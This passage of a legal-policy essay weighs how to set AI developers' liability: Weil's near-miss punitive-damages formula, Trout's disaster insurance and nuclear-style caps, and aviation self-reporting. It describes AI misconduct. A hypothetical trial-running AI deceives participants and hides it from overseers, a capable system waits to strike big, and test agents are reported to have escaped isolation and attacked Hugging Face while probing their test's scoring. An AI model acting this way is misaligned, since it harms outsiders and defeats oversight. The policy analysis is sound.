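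A defender of the fines could say that those 9,999 were not really mistakes. The Floud working party distinguished people who would not have reoffended from people whom the state wrongly considered dangerous. Bottoms and Brownsword denied that this distinction excuses detaining the first group. The distinction is more convincing for companies, because a model may be dangerous in the way that a car with worn brakes is dangerous even if it gets home safely, whereas a person can decide not to commit the crime. Still, the distinction shows only that the risk was real, not how much a company should pay for it.

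In *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling, Smart Prediction*, Beyleveld and Brownsword argue that the principles that limit punishment should also be the benchmark for prevention, because both can take away what people need in order to act at all. They therefore reject the view that none of these limits should apply to prevention because it manages risks and doesn't condemn anyone. Companies don't have lives or peace of mind to lose, so the argument applies to them mainly through their owners and employees. It would apply much more directly to an executive facing extra years in prison.

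The working party's last condition is that the state should check whether something milder would work before imposing an undeserved sanction. This applies to companies as easily as to people. Beyleveld and Brownsword discuss technologies that make an offense practically impossible, such as golf carts that stop when someone drives them out of bounds. A comparable measure for AI might be a system that can't run until outside testers have approved it, which a developer is likely to prefer to a $500 million fine. Beyleveld and Brownsword wouldn't accept such measures automatically, since a community might reasonably want people to choose to do right.

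### Four triggers and three developers

These proposals, together with the problem of developers that can't pay, suggest four conditions under which liability might depart from what is deserved: the threatened harm is large enough, it is likely or imminent enough, there is no milder way to prevent it, or ordinary liability would fail to prevent it because the wrongdoer would escape or couldn't pay.

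The last condition is familiar from the economics of deterrence, but criminal lawyers make similar allowances. *Deviations from Empirical Desert* (Robinson 2013) explains some uses of strict liability by the difficulty of proving guilt with unreliable evidence. The same reasoning might support departing from desert for AI companies if their fault is nearly impossible to prove. Ordinary liability fails especially clearly when nobody can insure a risk, and Weil's proposal for punitive damages relies on this failure.

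Suppose three developers are each worth $200 billion. The careful developer has taken every known precaution, but its model still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The reckless developer skipped cheap tests it knew it needed, and its model has a 1 in 2 chance of doing $20 million of damage. The third developer's model might also cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, but half of the experts put the chance at 1 in 100 and the other half at 1 in a million.

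| Trigger | Careful developer, very dangerous system | Reckless developer, mildly dangerous system | Developer whose danger is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large threatened harm | Met | Not met | Met, if a possible catastrophe is enough |
| Probable or imminent harm | Not met | Met for probability | Depends on which experts are right |
| No milder means | Perhaps met, since only delay or cancellation is left | Not met, since a regulator can require the tests | Not met yet, since a regulator can require more testing |
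| Ordinary liability fails | Met, since the company couldn't pay | Not met, unless it can hide the damage | Met, since the company couldn't pay |

A law that required all four triggers would not clearly apply to any of these developers, but one that required only one would apply to all of them.

The triggers based on size and on the failure of liability apply to the careful developer, which is the least to blame, rather than the reckless one, which is the most to blame. This makes some sense, because the reckless developer may already deserve a heavy fine that it can pay, so the law doesn't need to depart from what is deserved. But it would be strange to punish a company for a risk it had done everything possible to reduce. Since the careful developer has no more precautions to take, a larger fine could only make it cancel or delay the model, which the state could order directly.

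If fault were also a condition, as it was for the Floud working party, the state could still stop a careful developer from releasing a system, but it couldn't use the size of the danger to justify an undeserved fine. Bottoms and Brownsword's quarantine example doesn't show that this would be a mistake. Quarantine isn't a punishment, and the conditions for confining a sick person needn't be the same as those for fining her.

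For the third developer, the result depends heavily on how a court treats disagreement. The expected harm is $10 billion if the pessimists are right and $1 million if the optimists are. Giving both groups equal weight puts the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 200 and the expected harm at about $5 billion. Almost all of that average comes from the pessimists' estimate, so it would hardly change if the optimists lowered theirs to one in a billion. Averaging therefore lets a minority of pessimists trigger a departure, while waiting for agreement would let a few confident optimists block one.

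Bottoms and Brownsword had a related worry about the Floud report, which suggested that fear turns a risk into a danger. They thought this could justify mass detention based on irrational fear. Experts' estimates are better evidence than public fear, but a court would still need to know what the estimates are based on.

### Evidence about something that has never happened

The condition that ordinary liability would fail is the easiest to get evidence for. A court can compare a company's assets and insurance with the loss it might cause, without knowing how probable that loss is. Even the optimists agree that the third developer couldn't pay $1 trillion. But this shows only that liability wouldn't give the company enough reason to take care if the danger is real. A small company could also have too little money and insurance to cover an accident with its delivery van.

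Evidence about the size of a possible harm is harder to get, but engineers can study what a system controls and what would happen if it failed or someone misused it. Some AI statutes already use thresholds of deaths or dollars. However, a requirement that harm be possible is easy to satisfy, because someone can nearly always describe a chain of events that ends in a catastrophe.

The worst problem is estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Meyerson explains that a prediction about a person always relies on a reference class, a group of similar people whose later behavior somebody has observed. A psychiatrist who seems to be judging only the man in front of her is implicitly comparing him with earlier patients. Without that comparison, Meyerson says, her judgment would be a guess. Nobody has a similar group of past AI catastrophes on which to base a prediction.

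Even a thousand safe releases of comparable models would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of catastrophe per release was below about 1 in 330. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 safe releases. By then, the models would have changed so much that the early releases would be weak evidence about the latest.

An estimate like 1 in 10,000 has to come from an argument about how the catastrophe might happen. An analyst could estimate the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, that someone tries to use it, and that the safeguards fail, and then multiply the three. Testers can provide good evidence about the model's abilities and some evidence about its safeguards. But the product might be wrong, because whatever leads someone to try might also make the safeguards fail, or because the analyst has left out the most important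 route to catastrophe. Morris and Miller's comparative condition is easier to meet than an absolute one, because testers may be able to show that one company's safeguards fail ten times as often as another's without knowing how likely either company is to cause a catastrophe.

It is also hard to prove that no milder means would be enough. The state would have to show that inspections or mandatory tests would leave too much danger and that a larger fine would leave less, though nobody has seen either prevent a catastrophe. Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, whom Beyleveld and Brownsword quote, accept coercion only as a last resort. If that means trying everything else first, the rule is sensible for shoplifting but dangerous for a catastrophe, because there may be no chance to try again after the first failure. A workable version would depend on whether the milder measure is likely to be good enough,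 judging by tests and smaller accidents.

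## How large should damages against an AI developer be?

The law professor Gabriel Weil has worked out in some detail how a court could set the amount. Since the developer can't pay for a catastrophe, he would make it pay for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

### Strict liability, insurance and near misses

Under Weil's proposal, a developer would owe compensation even if it took reasonable care, and would have to carry more insurance as its models became more dangerous. It would also pay punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents caused by a failing that could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe.

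Weil wants strict liability because courts consider only some of a defendant's choices when they decide negligence. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed to make the trip or drive such a heavy car. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects courts to be just as narrow about AI, asking whether the developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released the model. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, its victims can't point to a precaution that would have saved them. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil thinks courts could add powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

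*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) argues that Weil underrates negligence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could say the same about releasing a model. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. He would let victims reach a jury just by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, for example by stealing. He also repeats Shavell's point that negligence gives a company facing bankruptcy more reason to be careful than strict liability does. That is true, but it matters most for damages the company can't pay, and Weil's punitive damages are meant for cases in which the company has enough money to pay them.

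Weil explained the insurance requirement in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could deploy it only after finding an insurer willing to cover that much at a price the developer could afford. The developer would then pay for the risk from the start, and the insurer, whose job is to be cautious, would have a say in deployment. The insurer's say matters because some people in the industry think the danger is negligible. Weil's example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

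Weil put the limit of existing policies at about $10 billion, although his paper uses $1 trillion. He would start with a low figure and let developers show that they can insure more. If a company bought a $100 billion policy, only harms above $100 billion would count toward punitive damages. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that insurers may find such large and uncertain risks impossible to insure, and that they may supervise their customers less than reformers hope. Some states, including California and New York, also don't let companies insure against punitive damages, so insurers there could not price the near misses unless the law changed.

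Weil illustrates a near miss with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the humans in charge. The participants become ill and sue. Weil thinks everyone else was lucky, because a system willing to do this might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse, and the people who deployed it could not have confidently ruled that out.

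### Weil's formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the punitive damages S for a single plaintiff as

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the model. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm.

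EP is an elasticity. It measures the percentage fall in the uninsurable risk of catastrophe for each 1 percent by which precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1, but if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this elasticity across all compensable harms.

Without the last fraction, the formula would divide N among the plaintiffs in proportion to their injuries. The last fraction gives more to plaintiffs whose injuries the developer could have prevented in ways that would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

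### A $500 million award

The $200 billion developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 million, assuming that nobody could collect anything afterward. The model also has a 1 in 5 chance of causing a $20 million incident, so CT is $4 million. If the incident happens, CP is $20 million, treating all its victims as one plaintiff. Since there is only one kind of incident, its elasticity is also the average, and the last fraction is 1. The punitive damages are

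S = $100 million × (20 / 4) × 1 = $500 million

An easier way to get the same $500 million in punitive damages is to divide the $100 million by the 1 in 5 chance of a near miss. The punitive damages are 25 times the compensation, and the developer pays $520 million in total for an incident that did $20 million of damage.

That is far more than the harm done, but the developer pays it only one time in five, so it expects to pay $104 million. The harm it should expect to cause is also $104 million: $4 million from the incident and $100 million from the catastrophe. (If courts could still seize the company's $200 billion after a catastrophe, N would be $80 million and the punitive damages would be $400 million.)

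The calculation works only if CT is the harm to expect in advance. Weil defines it that way, but he also says that estimating it means determining how much harm the system has actually done. Here the actual harm is $20 million, which would reduce the award to $100 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $20 million in punitive damages for a $100 million danger.

Weil's own example has the same problem. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he supposes that 100 participants in the clinical trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that the system had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so he awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion altogether. That is the right amount if the trial was certain to go wrong. If it had only a 1 in 5 chance of going wrong,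 the total should be $10 billion.

Even $20 million is a strange amount to give someone for a $100,000 injury. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil discusses a law that would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The developer would pay the same either way, so the law would deter developers equally well as long as victims kept enough to make suing worthwhile.

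### Why precautions affect the award

Suppose instead that the developer's model can cause two kinds of incident, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening and doing $20 million of damage. In one, the model deceives people to finish a task, and in the other it makes mistakes in invoices. Precautions that halve the deception also halve the risk of catastrophe, so the elasticity for deception is 1. Precautions that halve the invoice errors reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, so the elasticity for invoice errors is 0.2. The average of the two elasticities is 0.6.

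Weil's formula gives about $833 million in punitive damages for the deception and $167 million for the invoice errors. The developer still expects to pay $100 million overall. If each incident cost the developer $500 million instead, preventing the invoice errors would seem as valuable as preventing the deception, and the developer would probably start with the invoice errors because they are easier to fix.

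But these weights only divide N among the incidents. If the precautions against each small incident did almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, the average elasticity would be tiny too, and the awards would still add up to N. In an online discussion, Weil suggests a stricter rule, under which punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. A court following that rule would have to consider EP itself, as well as its ratio to the average.

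### Preventing only the small incidents

Weil told Filan he worries that a developer might respond to the threat of punitive damages by eliminating near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. His formula gives some protection against this if juries apply it correctly.

If our original developer halves the chance of the $20 million incident, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10, CT falls to $2 million and the punitive damages double to $1 billion. The developer therefore still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, and saves only $2 million in expected compensation. If it halves the chance of catastrophe instead, it saves $50 million.

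The protection fails if near misses become too rare. If the incident had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening, the award would be $200 billion, everything the company has. Making the incident rarer than that would save the company money without making the catastrophe any less likely. A jury might also struggle to tell that an incident had become rarer, especially if it has only happened once.

### Catastrophes without warning

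Some catastrophes might have no near misses, and Weil concedes that his proposal wouldn't work for them. He writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable one, but if there are only ten, the limit is ten times. Our developer should expect 2,000 near misses per catastrophe, and five would be enough to cover a $1 trillion loss with $200 billion in assets.

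Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with no near misses in between. Weil replied that a system's only goal might be to finish its clinical trial, even if somebody caught it afterward, or that it might try to take control and fail. He added that developers only need to expect near misses, since the threat of damages could in principle make them careful enough that no company ever had to pay. Filan still thought ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims won't sue and juries are unpredictable.

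Weil's examples are plausible, but they involve systems that are shortsighted or not quite capable enough. A system that could recognize when a small crime would expose it might commit none until it could succeed at a large one. The proposal would then be least effective against the most dangerous models. Weil accepts that if near misses seem unlikely, we may need something else, such as requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must for new drugs.

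### A lack of precedent

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. They are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, partly for constitutional reasons. Weil would award punitive damages even against a developer that had taken reasonable care. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that nobody has used punitive damages this way before, and that the change would affect the whole of tort law.

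Weil doesn't expect courts to adopt his proposal. He told Filan that courts never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's simpler idea of raising damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability, even though those two are much more prestigious than he is. He still thinks lawyers should make the argument, because state courts have the power to accept it and even one state accepting it would help a lot. But he relies mainly on legislatures, which could drop the recklessness requirement for AI alone and tell companies in advance. Legislation would also be faster. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that tort cases can take years or decades, and that most settle, so judges rarely get to develop the law.

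Many lawyers think punitive damages express disapproval. If they do, there is a good reason for the recklessness requirement, because a careful developer that paid $500 million in punitive damages would seem to have done something disgraceful. A legislature could avoid some of this stigma by calling the payment something else, such as a risk charge. The developer would then owe the same amount without the court condemning its conduct.

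### Can a jury estimate the danger?

The hardest number to estimate is N. Weil would ask experts to list the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. They would multiply the two chances and the size of the harm together, then add up the results. Since the experts would probably miss some possibilities, Weil treats the total as a lower bound.

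Each side in a lawsuit would bring its own experts, and the jury would choose between them. Weil thinks this is good enough, because a developer deciding whether to take a precaution cares about the average award. If juries err about equally in both directions, the incentive will be roughly right. This argument is weaker when the errors are huge, because a company can't pay more than it has. An award a hundred times too large may only bankrupt the company, which doesn't make up for all the awards that were too small.

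Weil also argues that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must make it earlier, whereas a jury has seen how the system failed. But N should be what a reasonable developer would have estimated before the failure, and Weil says that experts shouldn't raise their probabilities just because an incident happened. The incident may show them where to look, or reveal what the developer should have known. A jury would have to be very disciplined to use it only for those purposes, especially with the victims in the courtroom.

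The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a rule that would leave juries less discretion. They would go through a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone, and punitive damages would grow exponentially with the number that applied. Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives every item equal weight, and some items, such as whether a system is improving itself, don't have yes-or-no answers. He would welcome a better formula that used numbers a jury could easily estimate, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

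Trout expects the estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, so developers won't learn much from them about which precautions to take. They might gain more by spending money on lawyers than on precautions. In the $500 million case, a lawyer who persuaded the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 20,000 would save the company $250 million without making anyone safer.

### The state as insurer of last resort

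Trout would have developers pay in advance. Under his AI Disaster Insurance Program, any developer that trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay the government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers.

A fair fee for our developer would be $100 million, whether or not anything went wrong. Trout's program therefore doesn't depend on near misses, and the four in five developers that were lucky would pay the same as the unlucky one. If what a developer deserves to pay is measured by the risk it took, the fee is no more than it deserves.

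The government would still need to know the risk. Trout proposes a regular survey of experts, including people at the AI companies, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents answer each question and predict how others will answer, and the government pays more for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expect most others to answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same. Developers would have a reason to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a company's answers when setting that company's fee. Trout also proposes that most respondents be independent and that anyone who colludes be heavily fined.

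This might be a good way to find out what experts believe, but it can't make their beliefs accurate. The payments depend on how the answers compare with one another, not on whether a catastrophe happens, so if the experts all make the same mistake, the fees will be wrong too.

The fee also needs to fall when a developer takes a precaution. Trout criticizes the American program for nuclear power because its fees depended only on how much power a plant could produce, so operators saved nothing by being careful. But he recommends basing his own fee on computing power, which could cause the same problem. If the fee were $100 million for every model of the same size, our developer wouldn't save anything by spending $50 million on safety. Trout's program would need the individualized fees he mentions. Weil objects to taxing AI models by size for a similar reason. He told Filan that every ton of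 carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two models of the same size can be very different, and it is hard to tell which is more dangerous before one of them fails.

Trout would use some of the money for safety research, which developers tend to underfund. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the usual version of this method, known as quadratic financing, a project that received $1 million from each of four companies would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single company would get nothing extra.

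Trout admits that the government can't compensate anyone for human extinction either. For that risk, the program is effectively a tax rather than insurance, and its value depends on whether the tax makes developers more careful.

### Should regulation come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should be secondary to regulation, and they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Lawsuits can help fill the gap until the United States has serious regulation of AI, and after that they can give companies another reason to follow the rules.

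They worry that liability affects companies only through the companies' own beliefs about risk. The company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its danger, and it won't worry much about damages it never expects to pay. A regulator can make every company take a precaution, whatever the company believes. They also worry that strict liability would discourage valuable models, because developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

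Weil would deal with overoptimistic companies by making insurance compulsory. If AI has benefits that developers can't capture, he would rather subsidize those benefits than let developers impose risks on other people. He thinks regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices but bad at getting companies to invent new ones, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. He would accept some regulation, as long as it didn't replace liability.

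Much of this disagreement is about whether regulators or developers know better which precautions to take. But perhaps neither knows because nobody has investigated, and liability could discourage developers from investigating. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that investigates its product may create evidence for people who sue it. Under Weil's proposal, the company would have more to lose, since an internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could cost it $500 million.

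Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer that caused harm failed to investigate or disclose it, or didn't employ independent auditors. They could also penalize a developer for leaving out a precaution that a comparable company used, if the omission probably led to a catastrophe. None of these rules requires a jury to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. But he doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In September 2024, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, but he now thinks regulation is urgent because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

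### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which a computer worm escapes from a developer's tests and damages machines around the world.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

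A court applying Weil's proposal would first need to know how much the intrusion cost Hugging Face and anyone else it harmed. It could decide who was responsible fairly quickly, because OpenAI has largely answered that question.

The court would also need a ground for liability. The agents were taking part in a test, so product liability might not apply. Ramakrishnan gives models that escape from their testing environments as a case that negligence can cover and product liability can't. Under negligence, the court would ask how OpenAI isolated the agents, whether it had checked that the isolation worked, who was watching them, and whether earlier tests had given any warning. Under strict liability, the court could award compensation without answering most of these questions, but the answers would still help to show what OpenAI should have known about the danger.

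The harder question is whether this was a near miss for a catastrophe. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI could argue that agents with such a narrow aim would never have caused a catastrophe. On Weil's approach, the strength of that argument depends on whether the company could have been confident of this before the test began. Hugging Face could reply that hundreds of agents had attacked a real company without permission, and that agents with a different aim might have done far more damage. The court would need evidence about what else the agents could have reached, what they could have done there, and how quickly someone would have stopped them. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents, which would be relevant to the last of these.

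The elasticity would depend on which precaution the court considered. Cutting off the agents' access to Hugging Face would have prevented this intrusion but not an attack on someone else. Isolating them properly, or noticing that they were communicating, would probably have reduced many other dangers too. The court would have to decide which of these precautions OpenAI would have chosen if it had expected to pay for the intrusion. It would also need to estimate how likely such an incident was, because the award should be much smaller if the near miss was almost certain to happen than if it was unlikely.

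A court may never consider any of this. Nvidia will soon own Hugging Face, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (The Next Web, September 2026). Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and might not want to sue a customer. If the companies settled privately, nobody would have to estimate N.

Much of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from OpenAI's own report and from METR, which probably could not have studied the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's cooperation. If a $500 million award had depended on what METR found, OpenAI's lawyers might well have advised against cooperating.

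## When might lower liability prevent more harm?

A company that expects to pay $500 million whenever it admits to a near miss has a strong reason to keep quiet, and if it does, other developers can't learn from its mistake. So a consequentialist who wants larger sanctions for some purposes may want smaller ones for others. Smaller sanctions might persuade companies to report incidents, keep risks insurable, reward developers for following safety standards, or stop careful firms from leaving the field to careless ones.

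All of these are arguments that lower liability would prevent harm. People also favor it because they want the AI industry to grow, or want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Those may be good aims, but they would be reasons to lower liability even if more people got hurt. One way to tell whether a reduction in liability prevents harm is to ask what a company has to do in return for it. If the company has to do nothing, or only what it does already, the reduction probably isn't preventing much harm.

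### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

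The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a program for reporting such incidents. Few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and passes on warnings about the hazards. The FAA may not use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

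A pilot who files a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System also gets some protection if the FAA learns of his mistake in another way. The FAA waives the fine or suspension if he sent the report within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or mistakes that show he isn't competent to fly. Even when the waiver applies, the FAA can find that he broke the rule.

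The best evidence that the system works is that people use it. NASA has received roughly two million reports and now gets about 100,000 in a normal year. An earlier experiment suggests the waiver is part of the reason. In 1968, the FAA promised not to punish pilots who reported near collisions. Reports rose sharply, then fell again after the promise lapsed. It is much harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also got collision-avoidance equipment, better ground-proximity warnings and better training.

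An AI version would have to work somewhat differently. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing the company's name from a report about 1,200 escaped agents would do little to hide which company it was. Pilots also report their own mistakes, while a company's lawyers review its reports first. Letting individual engineers report confidentially might be closer to what NASA does.

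The aviation waiver wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face intrusion either, if we treat a break-in at another company as an accident. It would have covered an earlier report that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, provided nobody had been harmed yet, and other developers could have used a report like that.

### How large a discount for confessing?

Suppose our developer has had its $20 million incident and would owe $500 million in punitive damages if anyone found out. If it hides the incident, someone has a 40 percent chance of discovering it. Hiding the incident therefore costs the company $200 million on average, while reporting it costs $500 million for certain, so the company hides it.

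The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A state can charge companies that confess slightly less than they would expect to pay if they hid the incident, here just under $200 million. This hardly weakens deterrence, even though it looks like a large downward departure, because the company expected to pay only $200 million anyway. The state also learns about every incident and saves the cost of investigating.

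A $200 million charge is too low to make the developer take the $50 million precaution. The incident has a 1 in 5 chance of happening, so the developer expects to pay only $40 million in punitive damages. The state could instead keep the charge for a confessed incident at $500 million and charge more than $1.25 billion for a hidden one. The developer would then rather confess, and would also take the precaution. Reporting depends on the gap between the two sanctions, so the lower one can be the full deserved amount if the state is willing to raise the other.

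But a $1.25 billion sanction for concealment works only if the company can pay it and someone can tell whether the company hid the incident or didn't know about it. The sanction would not apply to a developer that didn't know because it never looked.

### Nuclear power's capped liability

In the 1950s, American utilities didn't want to build nuclear plants that might bankrupt them, and insurers couldn't cover the worst conceivable accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since amended many times and extended through 2065.

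The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and the shared payments come to about $16 billion, and nobody in the industry owes anything beyond that. For a larger accident, Congress has promised to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate the public, which could mean taxing the industry or using public money.

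In return for the cap, the Act makes it easier for victims to win. After what the law calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, operators can't defend themselves by saying that they took reasonable care. The insurance also covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the company that designed the reactor, so victims don't have to work out which company to sue. But these benefits depend on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applying that label, and it decided that even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 didn't qualify. Insurers paid about $71 million over that accident, far below the limit.

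Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to the industry. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at more than $20 million per reactor per year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimate depends mostly on how likely one thinks a very large accident is, and judging that likelihood is also the main difficulty with AI.

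Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and shares good practices among them. In one case that Trout describes, the institute had warned a utility's managers without effect, so it took the warnings to the utility's board and to the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

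### Trout's cap for AI developers

Trout's state insurance program was for disasters that private insurers can't cover. For catastrophes they could cover, Trout proposes an arrangement modeled on the one for nuclear power. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon), or what the system damaged.

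The developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited. Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer, even if a customer had used the model. Trout thinks developers are usually the ones who can prevent an accident most cheaply, especially as models act more independently and customers understand less about them. But a hospital or power company that deployed a model recklessly would owe third parties nothing, unless the statute made an exception.

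Trout would limit liability mainly so that developers can get insurance, which he would make compulsory. Insurers won't sell unlimited cover for such an uncertain risk at a price developers could afford. Exclusive liability also helps, because insurers can offer more cover to a company if it is the only one that can be sued. If victims could sue a developer, its cloud provider and its customers over the same disaster, insurers would have to set money aside for each of them.

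He also expects insurers to make developers safer. Insurers often hesitate to pay for safety research because their competitors would benefit from it, or to give customers unwelcome advice because the customers might leave. But a catastrophe would be too big for one insurer to cover, so insurers would have to pool their money, as American nuclear insurers do. The pool would have few competitors to benefit from its research, and customers who disliked its advice would still need its insurance. Because there is so little data on past accidents, the pool would need to study how a disaster might happen and inspect the companies itself.

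This is plausible for reactors, which change slowly. An AI developer may release several models in a year, and the few people who can judge whether a model is dangerous mostly work for developers. Trout's comparison also depends on cooperation that AI companies might find hard to copy. When the utilities began inspecting one another, most were regional monopolies that had little to lose by sharing what they knew. If OpenAI and Anthropic inspected each other, each would be showing its most valuable secrets to a direct competitor.

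### Does a cap make developers careless?

The obvious objection is moral hazard, which means taking less care because somebody else will bear the loss. If a developer's liability is capped at $20 billion, it has no financial reason to stop a $20 billion disaster from becoming a $1 trillion one.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap set well above what developers own, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would make them pay for more of the risk than they do now. He thinks that raising the cap far beyond roughly $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful.

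Japan's experience supports the point about bankruptcy. Japanese law put no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, yet Tepco, which ran the Fukushima plant, prepared badly for a large tsunami. After the disaster in 2011, Tepco couldn't pay for the damage and the state had to rescue it. In 2016, the government estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, about $190 billion at the time. Unlimited liability gave Tepco little more reason to be careful than a cap equal to the value of everything it owned would have.

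But the reply works much better for some developers than for others. Suppose two companies' models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The law caps liability at $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover, and makes both companies insure up to that amount. Without the law, a startup worth $1 billion has an expected loss of $100,000, and a fair premium would raise its cost to $2 million, twenty times as much. Our $200 billion developer has an expected loss of $20 million without the law, and the cap would lower its cost by 90 percent, to $2 million.

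To avoid this, the cap has to be above $200 billion, as Trout's reply requires, and private insurers can't cover that much. Developers could fill the gap by pooling, as the utilities do. Suppose insurers cover $20 billion and six developers each promise $30 billion toward a disaster that any of them causes, which brings the total to $200 billion. A catastrophe would then cost our developer $30 billion instead of everything it has. Its expected cost falls to about $5 million, including a fair premium, and its five rivals take on another $15 million in total. Pooling therefore gives the rivals more reason to watch the developer, though the developer has less reason to be careful. Whether this makes a catastrophe less likely depends on whether the rivals can see what the developer is doing and make it stop.

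Trout's remark that a higher cap would only reduce activity is also a weak defense. The utility in Shavell's example should never have built its nuclear plant, however carefully it would have run it. If a model's dangers outweigh its benefits, the law should discourage the activity. Trout answers that AI may bring large benefits that its developers can't charge for. That may be true, but it is an argument for supporting the industry, and it would apply even to a model that had no effect on safety.

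### Would careful firms leave?

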